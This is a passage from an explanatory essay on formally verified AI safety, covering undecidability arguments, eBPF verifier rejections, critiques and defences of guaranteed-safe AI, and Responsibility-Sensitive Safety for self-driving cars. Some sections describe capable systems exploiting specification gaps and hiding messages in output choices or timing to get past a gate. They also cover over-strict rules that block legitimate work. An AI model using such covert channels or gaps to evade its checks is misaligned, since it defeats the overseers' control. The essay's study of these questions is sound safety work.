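- If p is above 0 but below 0.5, the program halts at least 99% of the time.

In each case p is more than 0.25 from the truth, so a calibrated A must never answer "halts". The program then halts at least 99% of the time.

The theorem also states that A always abstains, which this argument does not prove. Under the definition, A could answer "does not halt" up to about 26% of the time and still count as calibrated. The main point still holds, since A can never give the right answer. But the definition is unusually demanding, because the frequency of A's answers has to match the truth for each program, including one written to defeat it. Calibration normally requires only that a forecaster's stated confidence be right on average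 over many cases.

### Safety against generality

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from Rice's theorem. It argues that a system that keeps rewriting its own program can have a lasting certificate of safety only once it has stopped changing what it computes, and that it is then no longer general. If this were right, no system could be both safe and general.

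The paper's central theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next update will leave its safety status unchanged. The update can be any computable transformation whose effect depends only on what the program computes, as long as it makes at least one safe program unsafe. The theorem assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, so it does not cover specifications that only forbid harm, which a silent program always satisfies. But Rice's theorem gives the same result without this assumption whenever the update preserves the safety status of one behaviour and changes that of another.

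The argument fails in the step from the theorem to the conclusion. According to a corollary, even when the current program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be. This is contradicted by the paper's own example, where "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the update produces a program that can answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with.

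The corollary also infers "no changing system can have a lasting certificate" from "no algorithm works for all systems". Suppose that all of an agent's payments go through a fixed module with a weekly limit, and that no update can alter or bypass the module. One proof about the module then covers every later version of the agent, however much the rest of it changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply once designers restrict the permitted updates, but says the restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The size of that loss depends on which updates are excluded.

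Another of the paper's theorems shows that a harmful system can, at every stage of its development, fool any verifier that only checks behaviour on a finite list of inputs. The theorem does not apply to a verifier that reads the code and proves something about all inputs.

### How often verifiers reject safe programs

None of these theorems establishes how often a sound specification forbids a safe action. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs consulting the AI system might arise naturally once such systems are general-purpose. Such a program would still have to do the opposite of what the verifier predicts, and agents that book flights or sort files have no reason to run one. CSER observes that writing a program whose outcome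 is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

In Linux, a technology called eBPF lets developers run their own programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, after a verifier has proved each program safe (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*). The verifier also rejects some safe programs. In a proposal to the kernel's developers, Sun (2025) attributes these rejections to imprecise methods, such as storing only a range for each value and ignoring the relations between values.

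For example, suppose that x lies between 0 and 10 and y is a copy of x. Then y − x is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −10 to 10. If the program uses y − x as a position in a table, the verifier will report that the program might read outside the table.

Sun proposes that the kernel keep its quick checks. When they fail, a program outside the kernel does the heavy reasoning and returns a proof, which the kernel only has to check. With this method, the verifier could accept 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79%), according to figures that Starovoitov (2025) quotes in a reply. Sun got the 512 by removing duplicates from 1,588 compiled files. The verifier had rejected the 403 programs because it used a quick method of analysis, not because of Rice's theorem. The sample contains only rejected programs, so it doesn't show how often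 the verifier rejects a safe one.

Rejections are a bigger problem when developers cannot tell what to repair. Zheng and colleagues studied 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where verification stopped, which may not be the point in the program where the necessary proof was lost.

### Designing systems so that they can be verified

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, answers the objection from the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, since engineers can design their systems so that proofs are possible. Melo and colleagues formalize this argument. They start from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields an infinite family of systems that are safe by construction, although no algorithm could identify every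 safe system among all programs.

Linux already works somewhat like this, since developers who want to run code in the kernel have to write programs that its verifier can analyze. Omohundro would extend the principle to AI by having infrastructure reject any request without a proof that the request obeys the rules. A capable AI would do the difficult work of finding the proof, and a simple program would check it.

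Critics object that designers control only their own system. A program can carry a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, but it is far harder to prove that its ordinary queries will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That proof would need a model of the server and of everything else the program might affect, and requiring proofs doesn't produce those models. The objection is sound, but it concerns the world model and the specification, so it doesn't refute Omohundro's point that undecidability need not stop engineers from verifying the systems they choose to build.

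Forbidding safe actions also makes a system less useful. Melo and colleagues describe a shield that works with any AI model that is guaranteed to finish running. If a judge function rejects the model's output, the system returns a standard output that passes the judge function. The standard output may be less accurate than the one it replaces, and they regard defining the judge function as the main practical difficulty. If the function relies on a crude proxy, the system will often replace answers that would have harmed nobody.

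## The argument that open-ended tasks leave no acceptable middle ground

A designer can loosen a rule that blocks too many harmless actions and tighten one that lets too much harm through. Several critics of formal methods give reasons to doubt that this adjustment can reach an acceptable point when the task is open-ended. Put together, their reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. A guarantee needs a specification that a machine can check.
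2. In open-ended work, whether an action is harmful depends on context and intent.
3. Any rule that a machine can check therefore either admits harm or forbids useful work.
4. A capable optimiser finds whatever harm the rule admits.
5. Users abandon a system that forbids too much.

The conclusion is that a loose rule is too dangerous, a strict rule is too costly, and nothing between them is acceptable.

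Each critic holds only part of this argument, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI accept some of its premises. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the fullest reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly answers Andrew Dickson, who wrote the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of a popular software-testing library who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

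### A guarantee needs something to check

Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, starts from the first premise in its essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. Software can't be verified until someone writes a specification for it. The essay distinguishes work that is only expensive from work that nobody knows how to do. A formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be very expensive, but engineers have verified a compiler before and know how to do it. Nobody knows how to produce a verified web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser should do.

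Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format, which has a published standard and many working readers. The finished specification didn't match how existing PDF readers behave or settle how they should. Users tend to blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each slightly differently. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad.

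These difficulties concern complete specifications of ordinary software, but a guarantee can be worth having without a complete specification. The compiler for the Rust programming language can guarantee that a program will not cause memory errors, whatever else the program does. Likewise, no one needs to define a PDF to prove that a PDF reader never opens a network connection. A guarantee does require a specification, but only of the harm in question.

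Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose comment Ammann quotes, raises a different obstacle. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", he writes, because a proof would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know. David Dalrymple's earlier plan, *A list of core AI safety problems*, concedes that nobody will know enough to prove that an unlucky coincidence can never cause a catastrophe, so it aims for guaranteed limits on the probability instead. Such limits help with bad luck, but the calculated probability will not account for a new kind of vehicle unless the model is broad enough to allow for one. Dietterich does not conclude that safety is out of reach. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he treats it as continual work, in which engineers watch for anomalies and near misses and keep redesigning the system.

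Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since developers then have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why. Ammann replies that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do or optimise for. An outsider can audit an explicit rule more easily than a "constitution", a list of written principles used to train a chatbot, because the constitution's effect on the chatbot's behaviour is unclear. These replies answer the charge that relying on assumptions and specifications is a special weakness of formal methods, but they do not show that anyone's specification is good enough.

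Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to produce. Dickson doubts that it will help as much with modelling and specification, which he considers more difficult. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft rules and look for counterexamples while people keep control of the result. But in Galois's experience, when clients are asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often say they have never thought about it. An AI assistant can find more such questions, but the essay says it can't tell people what to want.

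### Harm depends on context and intent

An assistant's answer about how to open a lock is useful if a locksmith asks and harmful if a burglar does. Dickson applies the point to false beliefs and warns against expecting "chatbots that come with proofs that they will never misinform". Dalrymple and colleagues concede nearly the same about harmful advice.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to prove the premise formally. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful and S the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young argues that I(O; S) < H(O) for any ambiguous concept that exists independently of the specification, and therefore that every specification of harm is incomplete.

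By definition, I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S), where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. The inequality therefore holds exactly when the specification leaves some uncertainty about harm. Young infers that it does by assuming that harm is external to the specification. This assumption is plausible for a word like "harm", but it is most of what the theorem was meant to establish.

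The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gap is, or whether the errors consist of permitting harmful actions or blocking harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 100 possible actions are harmful, and a rule blocks those 10 and 2 harmless ones. The rule captures about 83% of the information about harm, so it is incomplete in Young's sense, but it permits no harmful actions and blocks only 2 of the 90 harmless ones. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, but a rule that permitted all the harmful actions and blocked all the others would get a perfect score.

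Ammann's main reply is that safety covers only part of what people want. Designers can specify which states of the world a system may enter in a particular setting, and specify the desired result separately. The verifier then has to solve a "reach-avoid" problem by showing that the system reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state. A delivery drone, for example, has to reach the customer and stay out of the airspace around an airport. The designers don't have to work out what the customer intends to do with the parcel, as long as someone else is responsible for its contents.

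Hatfield-Dodds took a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to mean that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which he said would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, and that the machine would only have to be unable to make anything else. Such a rule is easy to check because the board has already considered the context, but it blocks every sequence the board has not reviewed, including the new ones that researchers often want.

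Ammann suggests checking the sequence itself to see whether any protein it codes for could help a virus enter a human cell. This test would also exclude some gene therapies. To recover useful sequences, she would build a stock of antibodies and refuse synthesis only where no antibody could neutralise the protein. The rule could then loosen because the antibodies would have made the world safer. She acknowledges that the plan is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, so a poison that works in another way would need a separate rule.

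Ammann accepts the premise for some kinds of work. She considers the method poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out, as it does on an electricity grid. If each of a million households has an independent 50% chance of switching on a kettle, the number that do so will be within 1,000 of 500,000 about 95% of the time. This estimate would not hold if the households' choices were linked, for example because they were all watching the same football match. Averaging doesn't help predict whether a particular person will forward an email to a journalist.

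### Every rule errs in one direction or the other

*Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the third premise with a pair of scissors. Safety scissors that are just sharp enough to cut paper can still injure someone. If the manufacturer covers the blades in foam rubber, the scissors are safer but no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that helps only if someone can name something very useful to do with cut clay.

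Yudkowsky's AI example is a superintelligent system that outputs only a single bit, confirming that a given mathematical theorem is provable. People could probably trust the bit, because a proof checker would verify the result. But Yudkowsky wants AI that could help to save the world, and nobody knows how to do that by learning which theorems are provable. A mathematician might still find the same system very useful. "Safe but useless" is thus a judgement about one safety measure and one purpose. Yudkowsky presents it as a criticism that someone may make of a proposal, and he does not claim that it is true of every possible rule.

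The premise does hold whenever the checker lacks the information needed to distinguish appropriate trajectories from harmful ones. Suppose it receives only the question about the lock and the assistant's draft answer. The locksmith's trajectory is appropriate and the burglar's is harmful, but they look identical to the checker, so it has to permit both or forbid both. More information would make both wrongful refusals and harmful assistance rarer, but wouldn't eliminate either. For example, a checker that could also see a trade licence could separate most locksmiths from most burglars, but it would still refuse a locksmith whose licence had just expired and help a licensed locksmith who also burgled houses.

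In an online discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic described a case in which the missing information would stop nearly all work. Some programs contain security flaws that nobody has discovered. If the world model cannot distinguish such a program from a safe one, a conservative gate can never let any code run. The critic thought that a model able to distinguish them would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it was meant to check.

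An advocate answered that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification. Engineers can prove a cryptographic protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. They can also show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The advocate hoped for similar proofs that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer or communicates outside a trusted channel. The critic wanted interesting cases that conventional tools cannot already check. The advocate then suggested using a detailed model of the human body to test whether an AI-designed drug is harmful to swallow, though nobody has such a model yet.

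The exchange does not refute the premise for code of unknown quality, but it weakens it for harms that pass through a few known channels. If an agent has no network connection, proving that it sends nothing over the network does not require a theory of how its messages would affect people. The agent also cannot send useful messages, so the loss of usefulness depends on whether the task needed them.

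### A capable system finds the gap

Advocates hold the fourth premise at least as firmly as critics do. Omohundro expects increasingly powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness in safety or security, which is his main argument for requiring proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly infer from Goodhart's law that a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable when a strong planner is searching for ways to satisfy it.

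An output that satisfies the specification could still hide a message, for example in details of an engineering design that the specification leaves open. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is correct and that no other solution is. The system can then only give that answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit, as with the theorem machine that Yudkowsky describes. This limit holds only if the gate also controls timing, because a system that could answer at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments could convey about 10 bits through the delay alone.

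Few open-ended tasks have a unique solution. If an email has 20 places where either of two phrases would do, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, acceptable versions, and a system can encode 20 bits of information in its choice among them. Ammann would let designers cap this information instead of requiring a unique solution. Nobody knows how many bits a hostile system would need to manipulate a reader, so the cap would have to be a guess.

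A limit on the loss itself, such as a weekly cap on payments, holds no matter how cleverly the system searches. Young proposes physical limits for the same reason. A circuit breaker responds to the current regardless of what the software does, and a similar device could cap a robot's speed, force or reach. Such caps address the premise without requiring anyone to close every gap, although an arm too weak to injure anyone may also be too weak to lift a crate. They also do little to prevent harms that take hardly any force or money, such as leaking a password.

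### People stop using a system that forbids too much

None of these critics states the fifth premise in quite this form. Yudkowsky judges usefulness by whether the system serves a purpose, and a system could fail that test while customers still enjoyed using it. Hatfield-Dodds comes closest. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doubts that such software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will therefore still prefer the unverified system for some work, and someone will have to deal with its risks.

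He also thinks that offering people an AI that only answers questions is unstable. A user can ask it for the best action, written as a series of commands for a robot. A short loop that runs the commands and asks again turns the tool into an agent.

Omohundro disagrees that restricted systems would lose much. He argues that an AI that accepts formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. The proof-checking infrastructure he proposes would also apply to a user's loop. The question then becomes whether the first premise holds, because somebody has to state the problem formally. A grid operator may be able to do that, but a tenant who wants a firm yet friendly letter to the landlord can't.

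Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for the cost of a safety measure, which gives developers an incentive to skip it. They expect the tax to fall over time because developers could reuse a specification and its verification methods for each new AI system, whereas they would have to repeat a thorough set of tests. Reuse lowers the cost of verification, but it does not recover the useful actions that a strict specification forbids.

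Users can switch away from a strict system only if a less strict one is available. Dalrymple and colleagues compare advanced AI to aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and want developers to bear the burden of proof once a system passes certain thresholds of risk or capability. If a regulator imposed this burden on every supplier, customers could not switch to a less careful one, though some might do without or look abroad. Without such a regulator, the developer may respond to complaints by loosening the specification until customers return. The likely result is then a popular system that allows more harm, rather than a safe one that nobody uses.

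### Many narrow guarantees

Ammann recommends the method for areas that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She does not claim that one specification could cover everything a general assistant does. She argues that generality can come from the workflow, because many narrow guarantees could together cover a wide range of work if engineers could quickly produce a world model, a specification and a verifier for each new application. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has funded work on tools for this purpose.

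In his response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of the approach restrict it to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but call it necessary for current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. He notes that the two claims often come from different advocates.

Ammann's essay contains a partial answer. Verified software, power grids and water supplies would limit the damage that an unverified AI, or a person using one, could do. A narrow guarantee about a water-treatment plant can reduce the risk from a general assistant that has no guarantee, but it would not protect someone whom the assistant persuades to stop taking their medicine.

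The workflow would also have to be fast. A library of finished specifications helps only when a request resembles an earlier one. Otherwise, a person or system has to write a new specification while the user waits, and may misunderstand the request. Narrow guarantees also don't automatically combine into a broader one. If two agents share a bank account and each has a proven spending limit of £300 a week, together they can still spend £600 a week.

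One commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if developers used powerful AI only where they could verify that a solution was correct and unique. No one in the discussion gave an estimate.

### How much harm, and how much lost work

The argument's five premises could all be true and its conclusion still false. Even if every rule makes at least one kind of error, some rules may make few enough errors to be acceptable, just as smoke detectors are useful despite false alarms. Showing that no middle ground is acceptable would require figures for how much harm the rules allow and how much useful work they prevent, and a standard for judging those figures.

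Suppose two assistants each receive 10,000 requests. The checker classifies most of them correctly, but some harmful requests look exactly like legitimate ones.

| | Narrow job | Open-ended job |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the checker cannot tell apart | 200 | 6,000 |
| Harmful requests among them | 2 | 60 |
| Harmful requests admitted if it permits them all | 2 | 60 |
| Legitimate tasks lost if it forbids them all | 198 (about 2%) | 5,940 (about 60%) |

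The third premise is equally true of both assistants. For the first, a sound rule blocks about one legitimate task in 50, which many organisations would accept. For the second, it blocks most of the legitimate work, and the loose rule admits 30 times as many harmful requests as it does for the first. Critics are right that open-endedness makes these figures worse, but how much worse is an empirical question, as is the effect of a little more information. If the second checker learned enough to settle nine in ten of the unclear requests of each kind, a sound rule would block 594 legitimate tasks, or about 6%.

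Counting cases is not enough, because harms differ in size. Two wrong refunds of £40 are a nuisance, while two releases of a dangerous virus could be a catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore favour a "societal risk curve", which sets how often per year society will tolerate events of each magnitude. Such a curve could allow frequent small losses and still forbid a catastrophe, even if that meant giving up almost any amount of useful work. An assistant with access to both a bank account and a virus laboratory might then need a loose rule for one and a very strict rule for the other.

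An imperfect specification should also be compared with what people would do without it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. People accept bridges at the lower rate even though it isn't zero. For an AI agent, the alternative may be a person who also makes mistakes, a slower program, or the same agent with no gate. A rule that allows some harm can be clearly better than having no gate but still a poor substitute for a person.

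Even people who expect the worst from advanced AI treat risk as a matter of degree. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares approve of justified risks and doubt that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. They oppose building one because they consider disaster the default outcome, not because a small risk would remain. If they are right about superintelligence, a rule that cut the risk by 90% would still leave far too much, but their reasoning does not apply to an agent that issues refunds.

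Hatfield-Dodds also calls the idea that anyone could build sound over-approximations that are not vacuous "risible". A vacuous model allows for so many dangers that almost no useful action passes. He asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers, and acknowledges that he might lose a bet if someone produced one. He adds that planning to monitor the system for surprises would be pointless if advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This second objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and operators would use monitoring to discover that it is wrong.

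## Self-driving cars: assumptions that keep a strict rule usable

The best-developed attempt at a specification that is both sound and useful comes from self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for how an automated car must behave around other road users. The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows, because test driving takes too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

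RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, provided other road users behave within reasonable limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from swerving into it. A rule against ever being in that position would keep the car from driving at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based the guarantee on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

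The world model behind RSS deliberately leaves out behaviour that is possible but unreasonable, so it is not an over-approximation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still call their rules "sound", but they mean that the rules match how people interpret the law. They also require the rules to be useful. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be very careful but would block traffic.

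RSS formalises five everyday rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### The following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

- v is the speed of the following car, and u is the speed of the car in front.
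- ρ is the following car's reaction time.
- a is the most the following car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the car in front will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it reacts, if it is accelerating as hard as it is allowed to. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader takes to stop.

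Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If the rear car has a reaction time of 1 second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap is 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3, or about 111 metres. If the rear car's reaction time is instead 0.5 seconds, its acceleration 2 m/s² and its braking 6 m/s², with the lead car's braking unchanged, the required gap is 15 + 0.3 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 metres.

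The proof that this gap prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. If the gap is safe now and later shrinks to d, the follower may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Since d is just large enough for this response, the cars cannot touch before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped, and from there the same argument applies again. The check needs only the current gap and speeds, so the planner never has to predict the distant consequences of an action. When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates a separate limit for each and obeys the strictest.

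*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that RSS is safe and optimal for movement along a lane. Under the same assumptions, a shorter gap would lead to a collision in the worst case. The rule is therefore no more cautious than its assumptions require, and the tradeoff between strictness and usefulness depends entirely on the numbers assumed. The table changes the three assumptions about the following car, first one at a time and then together. Its last row also changes the assumption about the lead car. The last column assumes 5-metre cars that all keep exactly the minimum gap.

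| Assumptions at 30 m/s | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s, acceleration 3, own braking 4, lead braking 8 | 111 m | 930 |
| Same, but acceleration 2 | 103 m | 1,000 |
| Same as the first row, but reaction time 0.5 s | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Same as the first row, but own braking 6 | 66 m | 1,520 |
| 0.5 s, acceleration 2, own braking 6, lead braking 8 | 39 m | 2,450 |
| Same as the row above, but the leader may stop instantly | 95 m | 1,080 |

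*ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a generator of dangerous test scenarios, also attributes the formula's conservatism mainly to the reaction time and the cautious braking assumptions.

The gap falls from 111 to 39 metres entirely because of assumptions about the following car. Its makers can make these assumptions true with better brakes and faster computers, and if they do, the shorter gap allows no extra harm. But the same car may be unable to brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues permit different values for rain, ice and snow.

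Better brakes can also make the formula's proof inapplicable, because the proof requires b to be smaller than B. Suppose a car reacts in half a second without accelerating and then brakes at 10 m/s², behind a leader that can brake at only 5 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the formula gives a gap of zero, but they would move 1.25 metres closer before the follower slowed to the leader's speed.

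### Assumptions about other people

It is harder to choose a limit for the lead car's braking because the follower cannot know what brakes that car has. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 11 metres less, and a follower 39 metres behind may hit it. A higher value for B covers more real cars but makes driving more defensive. At the extreme, the follower must treat every moving car as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values.

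Engineers have since standardised which assumptions to consider, but not their exact values. Standard 2846 from IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave (IEEE, 2022). IEEE approved an amendment in 2025, and a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how developers can choose and validate the values. According to IEEE's working group, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could therefore meet the standard and still hit a pedestrian its cameras missed.

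The RSS guarantee allows some deaths even when the cameras work. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it still has room to stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late, the car might hit them, but it isn't responsible under RSS. Without this assumption, cars would have to crawl past every pavement with people on it.

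RSS requires a car to compensate for some of other drivers' mistakes. If another driver fails to respond properly and the car can avoid a crash by braking or swerving without endangering anyone else, it must do so. But *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) shows that human drivers who break the rules can force an automated car to choose between hitting the car in front and colliding with the one behind. A ranking of the rules could determine which to break, but it would not prevent the crash. Qi proposes that automated cars keep an extra gap and prepare for moderate braking. Using recorded traffic, Qi estimates that this would reduce the risk from human error by 80% if half of all vehicles did it, but would also reduce road capacity by an amount that varies with traffic speed.

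### The cost in speed and road space

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested RSS on 6,146 episodes of real motorway driving in Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes. They considered the original rule too conservative, so they modified it. Their main change was to replace the maximum acceleration in the formula with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, which is zero if the car is cruising. In the 111-metre example, this alone reduces the gap to about 86 metres. They also added a small gap for stationary cars. In simulation, the modified rule produced higher speeds and shorter gaps, and RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of the near-crashes. But the new formula is sound only if the controller prevents the car from starting to accelerate just as the car ahead brakes.

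According to *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), automated cars already on the road leave longer gaps than human drivers do in congestion, where space is scarcest. At medium and high speeds they follow more closely than people do, which raises capacity. Whether small changes of speed grow as they pass from car to car depends more on how each car responds to the one in front than on the gap between them, so longer gaps would not necessarily stop that growth. The study measured driving behaviour, not the effect of a formal rule, so the long gaps may have other causes.

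Simulations that test driving software in unfamiliar settings show both kinds of error. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), planners built from explicit rules tended to fail by making little progress, while planners trained to imitate human drivers failed more often on safety. The planner that scored highest for avoiding collisions, at about 90 points, scored only about 50 for progress. Such figures depend on how evaluators define a finished task. In one experiment in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), cars with a protective braking layer stopped safely before an obstacle, and none completed its route. But the test ended whenever emergency braking brought a car to a halt, so no car could continue.

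*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air taxis, notes that the rule formally assures safety but guarantees nothing about traffic flow.

### The freezing robot

A robot crossing a crowd has no lanes or traffic lights to limit the movements it must allow for. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the crowd is complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could usually get through.

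Uncertainty about where people will go is one reason a robot may find no clear route. If the planner allows for everywhere each person might go, the possible positions spread out over time until they cover the floor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict individuals' movements better. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction would fail in a dense enough crowd. If the planner treats everyone's path as fixed, each additional person takes up some of the remaining floor until no clear route is left. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor even if the robot knows exactly where they are going.

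People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman's planner models this by predicting the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the width of the safety margin and α sets its strength. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths touch, about 0.4 at distance h and nearly 1 at three times that distance. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths and moves the robot one step along its path in that combination. The most probable combination can now be one in which people step aside, so the planner may find a route where there was none before. If someone doesn't step aside, new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that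 they will, and the robot goes around them.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, and these runs counted as unsafe. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63%), often because it crept along the walls and could not steer precisely enough. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 21 of 108 (19%). A third planner moved only straight ahead and discarded any speed with too high a risk of collision. It was always safe, but it stopped moving forward above 0.55 people per square metre, or 11 people in the test area.

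The cooperative planner gives up the worst-case guarantee because its path can depend on people making room, and such a path is not safe if they ignore the robot. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their planner assumes its predictions are correct, and that this is presumably untrue. The operator walking nearby probably also influenced the crowd, so the failure rates might differ for a robot on its own.

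RSS also relies on cooperation, but only within fixed limits. A car changing lanes may assume the driver behind will brake at a specified rate after a specified delay. This assumption lets the car enter gaps that would otherwise be too small, and the proof still covers everything other drivers might do within those limits.

### From roads to open-ended tasks

Designers of other systems can state their assumptions the way RSS does. An assistant's specification could separate what its developers can ensure, such as a payment limit the software cannot exceed, from what they expect of others, such as a bank checking the name on an account. It could also be limited to harm the assistant causes. An assistant that sends a correct invoice to the right client need not guarantee that the client will keep it confidential.

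The distance formula has no obvious counterpart for such an assistant. A car can only accelerate, brake and steer, and the danger depends largely on distances and speeds its sensors can measure. An assistant may combine hundreds of tools, and nobody can measure how close a draft email is to damaging someone's career. The RSS proof also needs a response that restores safety whenever the gap becomes too small. Braking usually does that for a car, but an assistant can't recall an email once someone has read it.

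Traffic law also gives drivers detailed norms of fault, which courts developed over many cases. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a society accepts. Formal versions of these norms still disagree. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied three of them to the same simulated collisions. Individually, they could attribute responsibility in 79.7% to 97.1% of the collisions, but all three could do so in only 73.8%. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can also assign blame to a driver who departs from the prescribed response in a way that helps others. Assistants that handle email or money have far fewer precedents to draw on.

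Finally, few drivers are trying to cause a crash, so it is reasonable to assume they will brake and steer normally. But some people who write to an AI assistant are trying to make it do harm. Assuming that every sender is honest would let the assistant do much more work, but the guarantee would fail whenever someone attacked the assistant.

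## Accepting bounded risk: thresholds, backup controllers and human approval

RSS keeps a strict rule usable by assuming that other people behave reasonably. Designers who cannot rely on such an assumption can weaken the rule by replacing "never do harm" with a limit on the probability of harm, a requirement that the system can always get back to safety, or an instruction to ask a person when in doubt.

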